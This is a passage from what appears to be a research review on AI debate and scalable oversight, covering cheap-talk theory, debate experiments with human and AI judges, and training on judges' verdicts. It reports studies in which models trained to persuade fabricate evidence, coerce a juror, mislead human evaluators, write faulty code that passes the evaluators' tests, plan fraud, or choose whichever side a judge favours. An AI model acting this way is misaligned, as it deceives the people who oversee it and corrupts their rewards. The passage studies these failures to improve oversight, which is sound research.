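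Hasani Balyani and colleagues then tested whether eight models could work out the equilibrium at each of four biases if told how many intervals it had. The four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did. At a bias of $d = 0.04$, GPT-5.5 placed two of its cutoffs at 0.1803 and 0.5118, where the exact answers are 0.18 and 0.51. No reasoning model had used the equilibrium without the hint.

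This is weaker evidence of strategic reasoning than it looks, because the formula for the cutoffs is standard and probably in the training data. As a control, the researchers gave the models a false hint about the number of intervals, stating a count that no equilibrium could have. Only Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the hint with any regularity, stating an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages. GPT-5.5 mostly followed the hint, so it may have been reproducing a familiar pattern.

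### Why telling everything paid better

The models had a good reason not to play the equilibrium. The judge in this experiment was a statistical program that the researchers fitted to each sender's messages, so it learned to correct for any constant exaggeration. Its estimates were right on average, which left them too low by $d$ from the sender's point of view, whatever the sender did. Vague messages only added error. If the intervals have lengths $\ell_j$, the sender's average loss is

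$$d^2 + \sum_j \frac{\ell_j^3}{12}.$$

With $d = 0.12$, the equilibrium has intervals of length 0.26 and 0.74, and the sender loses about 0.050. Revealing everything reduces the loss to its first term, 0.0144. In 29 of the 32 cells, the hint about the equilibrium worsened the sender's result.

Full revelation is better for the sender only if the judge adjusts to the sender's strategy. A sender gains by exaggerating more against a fixed judge, which debaters may well face in training, so the benchmark gives little reason to expect the models' openness to last. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say their results don't show what these models would do where vagueness helps the sender.

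An informative message helps a judge only if the judge can read it. With $d = 0.01$ and the hint, GPT-5.5 stated intervals from the correct seven-part division in 80 per cent of its messages. The study's original program treated the label "Interval 7" and a cutoff such as 0.51 as points on one scale, and reported that GPT-5.5 used only two distinct messages. Scoring the text directly revealed the error.

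### A proof that competitive debate may add nothing

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, apply cheap-talk theory to debate itself. Two debaters defend opposite answers, and each wants only to win. The judge has already seen their initial answers and reasons, and could decide from those alone with an error rate of $R_0$ at best. Chen and colleagues prove that

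$$\min_{J}\,\max_{e}\; P(\text{wrong verdict}) = R_0,$$

where $J$ is the judge's rule for reaching a verdict and $e$ is an equilibrium between the debaters. The best judge, facing the least helpful equilibrium, therefore gains nothing from the debate.

The judge can always ignore the debate, so the error needn't exceed $R_0$. It may also be no lower, because the debaters' payoffs depend only on the verdict, not on what they say. As in other cheap talk, there is an equilibrium in which the messages reveal nothing about the truth. Other equilibria may be informative, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so the proof shows only that debate isn't guaranteed to reduce the error.

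In the accompanying experiment, models had to detect errors in answers written by GPT-4. Chen and colleagues compared competitive debate with consensus-seeking debate and with collaborative debate, in which the debaters add missing evidence and concede correct points. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over ten runs. The score rewards finding errors and, to a lesser extent, avoiding false alarms. The first debater's model also served as the judge.

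| Debaters | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

The proof can't explain losses this large, because a perfect judge could ignore an uninformative debate and do no worse than it would alone. GPT-4o mini scored 81.0 alone but 62.1 after judging a debate. A more likely explanation is that the debaters exploited the judge, since the competitive transcripts contained many fabricated claims about the task and much overconfident language. The choice of judge also mattered much more in competitive debate. In one comparison, swapping judges changed the score by 22.9 points, compared with 0.03 points in collaborative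 debate.

Some of the loss came from the competitive format, which, unlike Irving and colleagues' proposal, made one model argue against its own view when both had initially given the same answer. Skipping those debates raised the competitive scores, but they stayed below the collaborative ones.

Training debaters to collaborate can't easily replace training them on verdicts. In Chen and colleagues' theory, collaborative debaters are rewarded for giving the judge information about the right answer. Calculating that reward requires knowing the right answer, which the developer doesn't. The experiment avoided this problem by instructing the models to collaborate instead of training them to.

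### What changes when the judge can check

The proof assumes that the judge's verdict depends only on the initial answers and the debaters' words. If the judge can check a claim, words that would win if true may lose if false, and the uninformative equilibrium can disappear.

Suppose 40 per cent of patches are secure and the initial answers don't help the manager tell which. A manager who rejects every patch is wrong 40 per cent of the time, and $R_0$ is no lower than that. Now let the critic name one attack, which the manager runs, accepting the patch unless the attack succeeds. A critic who knows of a working attack wins by naming it and loses by talking about something else, so empty talk is no longer an equilibrium. If critics find a working attack for 90 per cent of insecure patches, the manager wrongly accepts the other 10 per cent. The overall error rate is

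$$0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06.$$

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the check makes it a different game. Heckett and Conitzer (2025) study such games in general in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*. In their model, the true state of the world limits which arguments a debater can make.

Real debates are often somewhere in between. Chen and colleagues' collaborative format included a program that checked whether each quotation appeared word for word in the source. Removing the program lowered the score only from 86.20 to 86.15 in a single run. Collaborative debaters have little reason to fabricate, so this result is weak evidence of how much such a check would help in competition. A word-for-word match also can't show that a genuine quotation supports the claim attached to it, so a debater could misrepresent the task's requirements while quoting them accurately. The cheap-talk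 assumption still fits claims that nobody can check, such as a vague assurance that a patch is well designed.

### What untrained models can show

Honesty in one game is weak evidence of honesty in another. The models in the Crawford–Sobel game revealed nearly everything, while GPT-5.1, with no instruction to be selfish, planned to defraud its customers. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models easily break public promises out of self-interest. Instructions also affect honesty. Fraud nearly disappeared when Erlei and Meub told their experts to care only about fairness or about both sides' total payoff. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), explicit permission to deceive increased lying.

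How much a lie raises a sender's score is more useful for predicting the effect of training than how often an untrained model lies. In *Verification Required*, GPT-4.1 mini made essentially no false claims and scored an average of 0.46 as a sender, while Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2 both made many and scored 0.52. This comparison doesn't cleanly measure how much honesty lowers a sender's score, since Gemini 3 Flash also made false claims and scored only 0.45, and the models differ in other ways.

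*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested this more directly by showing four reasoning models, acting as buyers, two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features. All four chose the listing with invented features far more than half the time. A seller model that is honest by habit would lose most of these comparisons, but it has not yet been selected for making sales. If training rewarded sales to such buyers, even a seller that only occasionally invented a feature would learn to do so more often.

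## Debates between fixed models before human and AI judges

Training on a judge's verdict favours true answers only if they win more often than false ones. Researchers can measure this without training any models by taking questions with known answers, having two debaters argue for opposite answers, and counting how often the judge picks the right one. Most researchers compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for a single answer and the judge can at most ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge in a consultancy.

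### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

The earliest experiments found no clear benefit from debate. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue about hard reading-comprehension questions. One or two turns of argument did not make the judges significantly more accurate, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

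Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates and practised debaters. Their 19 participants, most of them from a university debate team, argued about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Debaters could quote from the story, and the software marked genuine quotations, but each round could reveal only about 2 per cent of the text. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent of the time after a consultancy, in which a single consultant defended the wrong answer half the time.

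The marked quotations are verifiable evidence, so this experiment resembles the disclosure games discussed earlier, and the judges' mistakes fit the theory of those games. An opponent helped mainly by showing what a single adviser would have left out. In consultancy, 52 per cent of the mistakes happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In debate, 46 per cent happened because the honest debater missed a helpful argument or quotation. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge stopped before either debater could answer the judge's final reasoning.

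When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate was no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have been good enough at deceiving as a consultant or at arguing as a debater. An experiment may therefore find no advantage for debate if its consultants are bad at deceiving the judge.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on nine sets of questions with AI judges, most of them weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. But it clearly beat judges answering alone only when the debaters could read an article that the judges couldn't, and even then judges did better by reading the article themselves. In mathematics, coding and logic, where judges saw everything the debaters saw, debate helped a little or not at all. The early gains came mostly from debaters passing on information the judge lacked, so they are weak evidence that debate helps a judge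 to reason.

### What assigned sides conceal

In most of these experiments, researchers assigned the sides, which makes consultancy look worse than it would be in ordinary use. If a consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always agrees with it will be right only half the time. A model that chose its own answer would usually choose the right one on questions it can answer.

Kenton and colleagues therefore also ran versions in which the consultant, or one of the two debaters, defended the answer the model itself preferred. The judge believed the consultant equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. In debate, the judge accepted the model's correct choices slightly less often than in consultancy, but rejected its wrong choices much more often.

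The judge's overall accuracy can hide this difference. Suppose a model chooses the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and the judge believes a consultant 80 per cent of the time regardless. The judge's accuracy is then

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74.$$

Suppose that in a debate the same judge accepts 75 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. Accuracy is then 73.5 per cent, almost the same as in the consultancy. But in the consultancy wrong answers win as often as right ones, so training on the verdicts would not favour right answers. In the debate, right answers win 35 percentage points more often. Debate can therefore improve verdicts in ordinary use less than tests with assigned sides suggest, and can improve the reward for training more than accuracy with chosen sides suggests.

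### People judging unfamiliar science

In October 2026, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reported on debates with no hidden text. For each of ten scientific and technological topics, such as nuclear fusion and quantum computers, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement from a pair over three turns of at most 100 words. The experiments produced 507 human judgements, and each person read only one debate or consultancy.

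One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, and the false one was that it paid for research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable. The debater with the true statement mentioned Concorde, which entered service in 1976. The other debater replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The rules forbade participants to look anything up, so they had to decide from the arguments and what they already knew.

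People chose a statement before and after the debate or consultancy. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of people.

| Format | Right before | Right after | Corrected, of those who began wrong | Misled, of those who began right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

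The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = .028), and consultancy brought no improvement. Debate helped because it changed the minds of 35 per cent of the people who were wrong but only 11 per cent of those who were right (last two columns). Consultants changed the minds of about 41 per cent of those who were wrong and 44 per cent of those who were right, as we would expect if people follow an adviser who is wrong half the time.

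Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, while debate raised it from 58 to 68. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that, for claims about COVID-19, consultancy also increased confidence more than debate did among people with mainstream views who stayed wrong. Across claims about COVID-19 and climate change, debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 per cent in accuracy.

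The gain of 16 percentage points in the 2026 experiment is probably an overestimate. The debate group happened to start well below 50 per cent, and with 92 people its final accuracy has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it may be no better than chance. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it. Their accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent and from 50.5 to 54.3 per cent, but neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests. Pooling the three groups gives a rise from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent, or about 10 points.

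Many people were still wrong after a debate. Among those who began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent, which is still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the researchers asked another group about a related question instead of the one debated, 58.4 per cent answered correctly, which was not significantly better than chance. So it is unclear whether people learned something about the topic or only which of the two statements to choose.

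Human judges' confidence after a debate gave some indication of whether they were right. Verdicts given with confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were correct 75 per cent of the time, but made up only 28 per cent of the total. A developer could get a more accurate reward by training only on confident verdicts, but would have to discard most of the debates. This would work only until debaters learned to make judges confident for bad reasons.

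### Why voting helped and discussion didn't

The largest gains came from combining verdicts. Each of 72 panels pooled the separate verdicts of three people who had read the same debate. A simple majority was right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. When each vote was weighted by the person's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Both gains were statistically significant (p = .028), but after the debate the weighted vote was right on only two more panels than the simple majority.

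If each person is right with probability $p$ and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

With $p = 0.586$, the pooled figure for individuals, this is 63 per cent, very close to the result for simple voting. The panelists apparently made different enough mistakes for voting to cancel some out.

Discussion after the debate did not make people more accurate. Groups who talked for three to ten minutes went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent accuracy, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

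Discussion could even make panels of AI judges less accurate. The researchers told each of several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the true or the false general belief about a topic, then had them read the debate and discuss it. Judges in the minority gave way much more often than judges in the majority. Minorities holding the true belief gave way more often than those holding the false one (25.8 against 17.7 per cent in panels of three, and 16.5 against 8.6 per cent in panels of seven). In panels of three, they did so despite being more confident. When the panels had to reach a consensus, discussion reduced their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent (p = .022).

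The difference between correct and mistaken minorities was not significant in panels of three, so it may be partly due to chance. It reversed when the panels contained different models playing different characters. In mixed panels of seven, 11.1 per cent of minority judges with the true belief gave way, compared with 27.8 per cent of those with the false one, a significant contrast with the uniform panels (p < .001). The researchers suggest that the results from the uniform panels could challenge the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But these results come from judges influencing one another after the debaters had finished. The judges were also told both to speak from an assigned belief and to revise it if the reasons were strong enough, so their behaviour may partly reflect how Claude Sonnet 4 handles that conflict.

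### AI judges who already know most of the answers

AI judges without an assigned belief started from a much stronger position than people, and debate had mixed effects on them.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
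| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | .17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | .48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

The facts were probably in most of these judges' training data. A judge that is right 85 per cent of the time has far more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned 17 of its 162 correct answers (about 10 per cent) and corrected 5 of its 28 wrong ones (about 18 per cent), so the debates didn't favour the false side, but they still lowered its accuracy. GPT-5.2 abandoned only 2 of 168 correct answers and corrected 13 of 30 wrong ones. The two judges began with almost the same accuracy, so what they already knew doesn't explain the difference. GPT-5.2 was evidently better at telling which arguments were good reasons to change its answer.

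Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with a consultant, falling from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent (p = .041), so debate had no clear advantage over consultancy for this judge.

The content of the arguments seems to have barely affected the three smallest models' verdicts. Llama was right 83.3 per cent of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42.4 per cent when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7 and 27.3 per cent. Reversing the order of the speakers, as Kovařík and Carey proposed, would have exposed this weakness even if no one knew the right answers. Researchers can cancel the bias by showing every debate in both orders, but a judge so easily swayed by position may also be swayed by features that debaters can control, such as length or tone.

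The judges differed more when they were assigned a false belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent after it read the debates, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent. GPT-5.2 had been the best judge at using debates when it had no assigned belief, so a judge's skill on neutral questions may be a poor predictor of its skill on questions where it is biased.

### A critic whose objections the judge can check

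*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines when debate can help an AI judge that sees everything the debaters see. A proposer solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argues for its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct, and the researchers check its verdict against tests or an answer key. In the comparison condition, the proposer argues for the same solution without a critic. No model has to defend an assigned false answer in either condition, which makes this a fairer comparison than most earlier ones.

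The table shows how many points a critic adds to a 100-point score that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. It also shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves instead of summarising what the debaters said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
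| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

(The gain for the larger Qwen pair depended on the wording of the judge's instructions. The gains in the last two rows were not significant.)

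The paper concludes that debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge treats the criticism as a claim to check. If a critic says that a program fails on a particular input, for example, the judge can learn whether the objection is sound by working through that input. A judge who merely notes that the critic disagrees has to decide whom to trust.

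Neither condition held in the two pairs that didn't benefit, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters. The paper attributes the lack of benefit to the judges not using the critic's signal, but by its own measurements these critics were no better than the judges at spotting wrong solutions, so there was little signal to use. The pairs that benefited were also the more capable ones, so with only five pairs, both conditions could just reflect general ability.

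The critics mostly helped judges catch wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, judges accepted incorrect solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often with a critic, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This is the kind of selective penalty that signalling theory requires. It is much too small to deter every false answer, but even small differences in winning rates can matter in training.

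A single critique produced nearly all of this benefit. Without the rebuttals, the judge reached the same verdict in 94 to 99 per cent of cases in the successful pairs. On the code problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap, so the judge needed an independent check, not just more argument. As in Glazer and Rubinstein's procedure with three named reviews, a long exchange may be unnecessary if the critic can point to a flaw that the judge can check.

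However, the critics in this experiment had not been trained to win, and they mostly erred by failing to object. A critic rewarded for persuading the judge might learn to invent flaws, and the proposer would then need a chance to reply. Code and puzzles have answers that are unusually easy to check, and the researchers leave open whether the same approach works for tasks like designing an experiment.

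### Do debaters argue worse for what they don't believe?

All these experiments treat the debater with the wrong answer as the liar, although that debater may believe what it says. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tried to measure belief separately. They collected 300 questions of morals or opinion, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. They asked each of four models every question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. "Belief" here means a stable answer, which they acknowledge is a fairly weak test.

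Each model then debated every other model on every question, arguing both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The researchers summarised the results as Elo ratings, the scale used to rank chess players. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed, and consultants also won more often when they did so. In debates where the speakers took turns, the gap was relatively small for o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash and larger for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

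Ratings of argument quality gave the opposite result. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that a model had written on the same question, one for that model's belief and one against it. It generally rated the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. If the models argued less well for positions they didn't hold, it didn't show in these ratings.

Shared opinions could explain both results. In the debates where both sides spoke at once, the judge chose the same side of a question 84.5 per cent of the time on average, whoever was defending it. Suppose a judge chooses its preferred side 85 per cent of the time, and a debater shares that preference on 80 per cent of questions. Even if the debater argues equally well for both sides, its winning rate when it argues for its own belief is

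$$0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.71,$$

and when it argues against its belief it is only 0.29. Having each model argue both sides makes the comparison between models fair, but it doesn't remove this effect. A better test would keep the question and the side fixed, and compare a model that believes that side with one that doesn't.

Carro and colleagues say their result supports the claim that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Even if the gap is real, it may exist because developers trained these models to be honest, which could make them less convincing when they defend a view they reject. If so, training them on a judge's verdicts could remove this tendency. Carro and colleagues note that lying takes people mental effort and becomes easier with practice, but they leave open whether the same is true of AI systems.

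The facts would put a debater who defends a false claim at a more lasting disadvantage. However willing the debater is to lie, the claim has less genuine evidence in its favour and gives an opponent more to attack. Questions of opinion can't reveal this disadvantage, because neither side is known to be false. The best evidence for it here comes from Michael and colleagues' human debaters, who were practised at arguing either side and had strong reasons to try to win. Their judges still usually found the truth, helped by genuine quotations that an opponent could point out.

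Debate may also fail in practice because models can choose the side they expect the judge to favour. Before some debates, Carro and colleagues let a model choose which side to defend and described a judge likely to disagree with its belief. The models often switched from the side they believed to the one they expected the judge to favour, and did so much less when they had no description of the judge. In the original proposal for debate, both debaters can choose their answers. If both choose a false answer that the judge already favours, neither has a reason to expose it.

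## Training and selection on the judge's verdict

The debaters in those experiments did not learn from the judge's verdicts. When a model does, researchers can compare its arguments before and after training to see which kinds became more common. The results differ sharply depending on whether the model faces an opponent.

### A prosecutor rewarded for persuasion

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained language models to prosecute criminal cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The 1,221 cases date from 1674 to 1913, and each has a fixed list of evidence. One model, the prosecutor, makes three arguments for conviction and may use only the evidence on the list. Another model, the juror, responds to each argument and gives its probability of convicting. The researchers could count the prosecutor's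 fabrications by checking for anything it presented as evidence that had no basis in the list.

The prosecutor's reward was $\mu_3 - \mu_0$, the change in the juror's probability over the three turns, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The reward did not depend on whether the arguments were true.

The stubborn juror started at 0.1. Before training, the smaller prosecutor, Qwen3-4B, raised this by 0.49 on average, and Qwen3-8B raised it by 0.37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by an average of 0.86, to about 0.96. Fewer than one game in ten can then have ended below 0.5, so an observer could infer almost nothing about the strength of the evidence from a conviction.

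Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. The prosecutors also distorted real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror, for example by urging it directly to change its estimate. This behavior carried over to two games the models had not trained on, in which a seller invites a buyer to view a house and a nutritionist advises a patient.

The jurors had no way to check evidence, and the smaller prosecutor fabricated it more often after training against the more sceptical one. It did so in 73 per cent of games after training against a neutral juror, who started at a probability of 0.5, and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn juror. This may be partly because the prosecutor had more to gain from the stubborn juror, whose probability could rise by 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the neutral juror.

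### Which arguments the reward favoured

Wei and colleagues also asked whether the reward specifically favoured misconduct. They sorted persuasive strategies into 31 acceptable and 11 misaligned ones, and collected 8,800 games played under various instructions, some of which told the prosecutor to use a single strategy throughout. They measured how strongly each strategy's use correlated with the juror's final probability.

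A simple correlation could mislead here. If prosecutors fabricate mostly when the real evidence is weak, fabrication will look ineffective because those cases are hard to win anyway. For each game $i$, the researchers therefore subtracted from the final probability $y_i$ an effect $\alpha$ for the model and instructions and an effect $\beta$ for the case:

$$\tilde y_i = y_i - \alpha_{c(i)} - \beta_{g(i)}.$$

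They adjusted the record of which strategies appeared in the same way, and correlated the two.

Misrepresentation, coercion and false information were among the strategies most strongly associated with a higher probability of conviction. But so were some acceptable ones, including logical argument. The reward didn't distinguish between them, which left training free to reinforce whichever successful strategies the model found first. (The correlations don't prove that each strategy caused the juror to change its mind. A longer argument, for instance, might contain more strategies and also be more persuasive for other reasons.)

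### Lies and mistakes

A prosecutor may fabricate evidence knowingly, or by mistake after losing track of what is on the list. To find out which, Wei and colleagues took fabricated claims from three stages of training and asked the prosecutor whether each was true. One came from the case of Francis Smith, who was tried in 1804 for killing Thomas Millwood after weeks of rumours about a ghost in Hammersmith. The prosecutor had claimed that nobody reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing.

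The fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise as false, but later versions of the prosecutor were worse at recognising any given set of fabrications. The models also made more errors when the question interrupted the trial than when it was asked separately. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication is deliberate deception and some is hallucination, where the model mistakes its own invention for fact.

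The errors made during the trial are more ambiguous, since a model trained to win might defend its claim even when the court demands the truth. It makes little difference to the juror whether the prosecutor knows that a fabricated claim is false, because a fabricated claim that wins a conviction is a deceptive signal either way. The prosecutor's knowledge does matter for choosing a remedy.

### What reduced the fabrication

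Telling the prosecutor which strategies were forbidden at first reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game, by 6 per cent for the smaller model and 14 per cent for the larger. Fine-tuning on clean example arguments reduced it further. But once training rewarded persuasion alone, the models soon went back to the forbidden strategies. In their written reasoning, they sometimes listed what was prohibited just before doing it.

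Training the prosecutor to recognise fabrications didn't solve the problem either. The models became almost perfect at the task but still used about as many misaligned strategies as before. The training gave the models no more incentive to leave out the false claims they could now identify.

A direct penalty worked better. An auditor model looked for each of the 11 misaligned strategies in a game, and each one it found lowered the reward by 0.3. In terms of the separating condition, this raised the cost of a false case, $k_F$. If the auditor catches a strategy with probability $p$, the strategy is worth using only if it raises the juror's probability by more than

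$$0.3\,p.$$

The penalty cut misaligned strategies by 57 per cent for the smaller model and 55 per cent for the larger, but it also made both models less persuasive than training on persuasion alone had. Starting from clean arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini gave the best results. It cut misaligned strategies by 72 and 60 per cent respectively, with somewhat larger gains in persuasion.

Most of the improvement was in coercion, while false and distorted evidence proved harder to remove. This may be partly because the auditor recorded only whether a strategy appeared at all, so a prosecutor who had already fabricated one piece of evidence received no further penalty for fabricating five more. If each false claim were penalized, every additional fabrication would increase the total penalty.

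The auditor and the juror were the same model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. So even if fabricated evidence readily persuades a judge, the judge may still be able to detect much of it when asked to look for it.

### Rivals who never answer each other

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, each chose the message they preferred, and training reinforced the majority's choice. In the version shown here, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

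The second column shows how far above 50 per cent the trained model's win rate was against its untrained version. The last two columns show the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as false or misleading.

| Market and model | Gain in winning rate | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
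| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False messages became more common in five of the six rows. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing where the article gave at least 78. But most of the increases are small in absolute terms, and in the last row training made the model more popular and more accurate.

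El and Zou's headline result for sales pairs a 6.3 per cent rise with 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Their headline result for elections combines figures from different models. The social media figures, a 7.5-point gain with 189 per cent more disinformation, come from the same model and training method.

The persuasive gains extended from simulated customers to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons.

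These markets have competition but no debate. Two writers with rival messages about one product have no reason to expose each other's exaggerations, and neither can reply to the other. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found a similar weakness in mathematics. Training exploited the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it scored one solution at a time. The judge often preferred a solution for reasons unrelated to correctness, although the hope had been that a correct solution would make a wrong one look worse by comparison.

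### People with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had already found this effect with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a model to score well on an automatic imitation of people's ratings. The researchers trained small models this way to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged the models' output from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

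| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | People's error rate | Wrong answers people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models barely became more accurate. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions can't explain the rise. According to the evaluators' comments, the trained models quoted selectively or invented quotations, and built consistent arguments for false answers.

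In both tasks, the evaluators had access to the evidence, since they could read the passage or run the programs. But a check deters false claims only if the judge has time to make it and makes the right one. In a pilot study, people wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the set. The trained model learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests. This is less surprising because the researchers had based the reward on the evaluators' habits. But the general chat preferences in the first row had no such connection to the task and produced a similar result.

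Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. It was almost perfect at detecting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the models that had become misleading through ordinary training. If some of those models' false arguments were mistakes rather than lies, as in the Old Bailey games, there may have been no deceptive intention for the probe to detect.

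### Choosing the most persuasive draft

Selection can also happen without training. The debater model writes several drafts, and a second model picks the one most likely to convince the judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to questions about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. As in the earlier experiments, debaters could quote the text, and software marked the genuine quotations.

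The same selection had opposite effects in the two formats. In debate, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because the side with the right answer gained more persuasiveness than the other side. In consultancy, the wrong side gained more, and the judge became less accurate. With the strongest selection, the best of 16 drafts, AI judges were right 76 per cent of the time after a debate and 54 per cent after a consultancy. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate and 78 per cent after a consultancy.

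Both formats used the same stories, debating models and quotation software, so the comparison is some of the clearest evidence that an opponent changes which arguments win. It doesn't show that an opponent would be enough without the quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that, without them, a debater could invent an alternative story in which the wrong answer was correct, and the judge couldn't find out. They also note that developers had already trained these models towards honesty.

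Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a similar method in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) to study open problems in programming, visual puzzles and mathematical proof. For each problem, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. If the judge ranks $N$ drafts from worst to best, and a debater draws $n$ of them at random with replacement and keeps the best, the chance that it keeps the draft in position $k$ is

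$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

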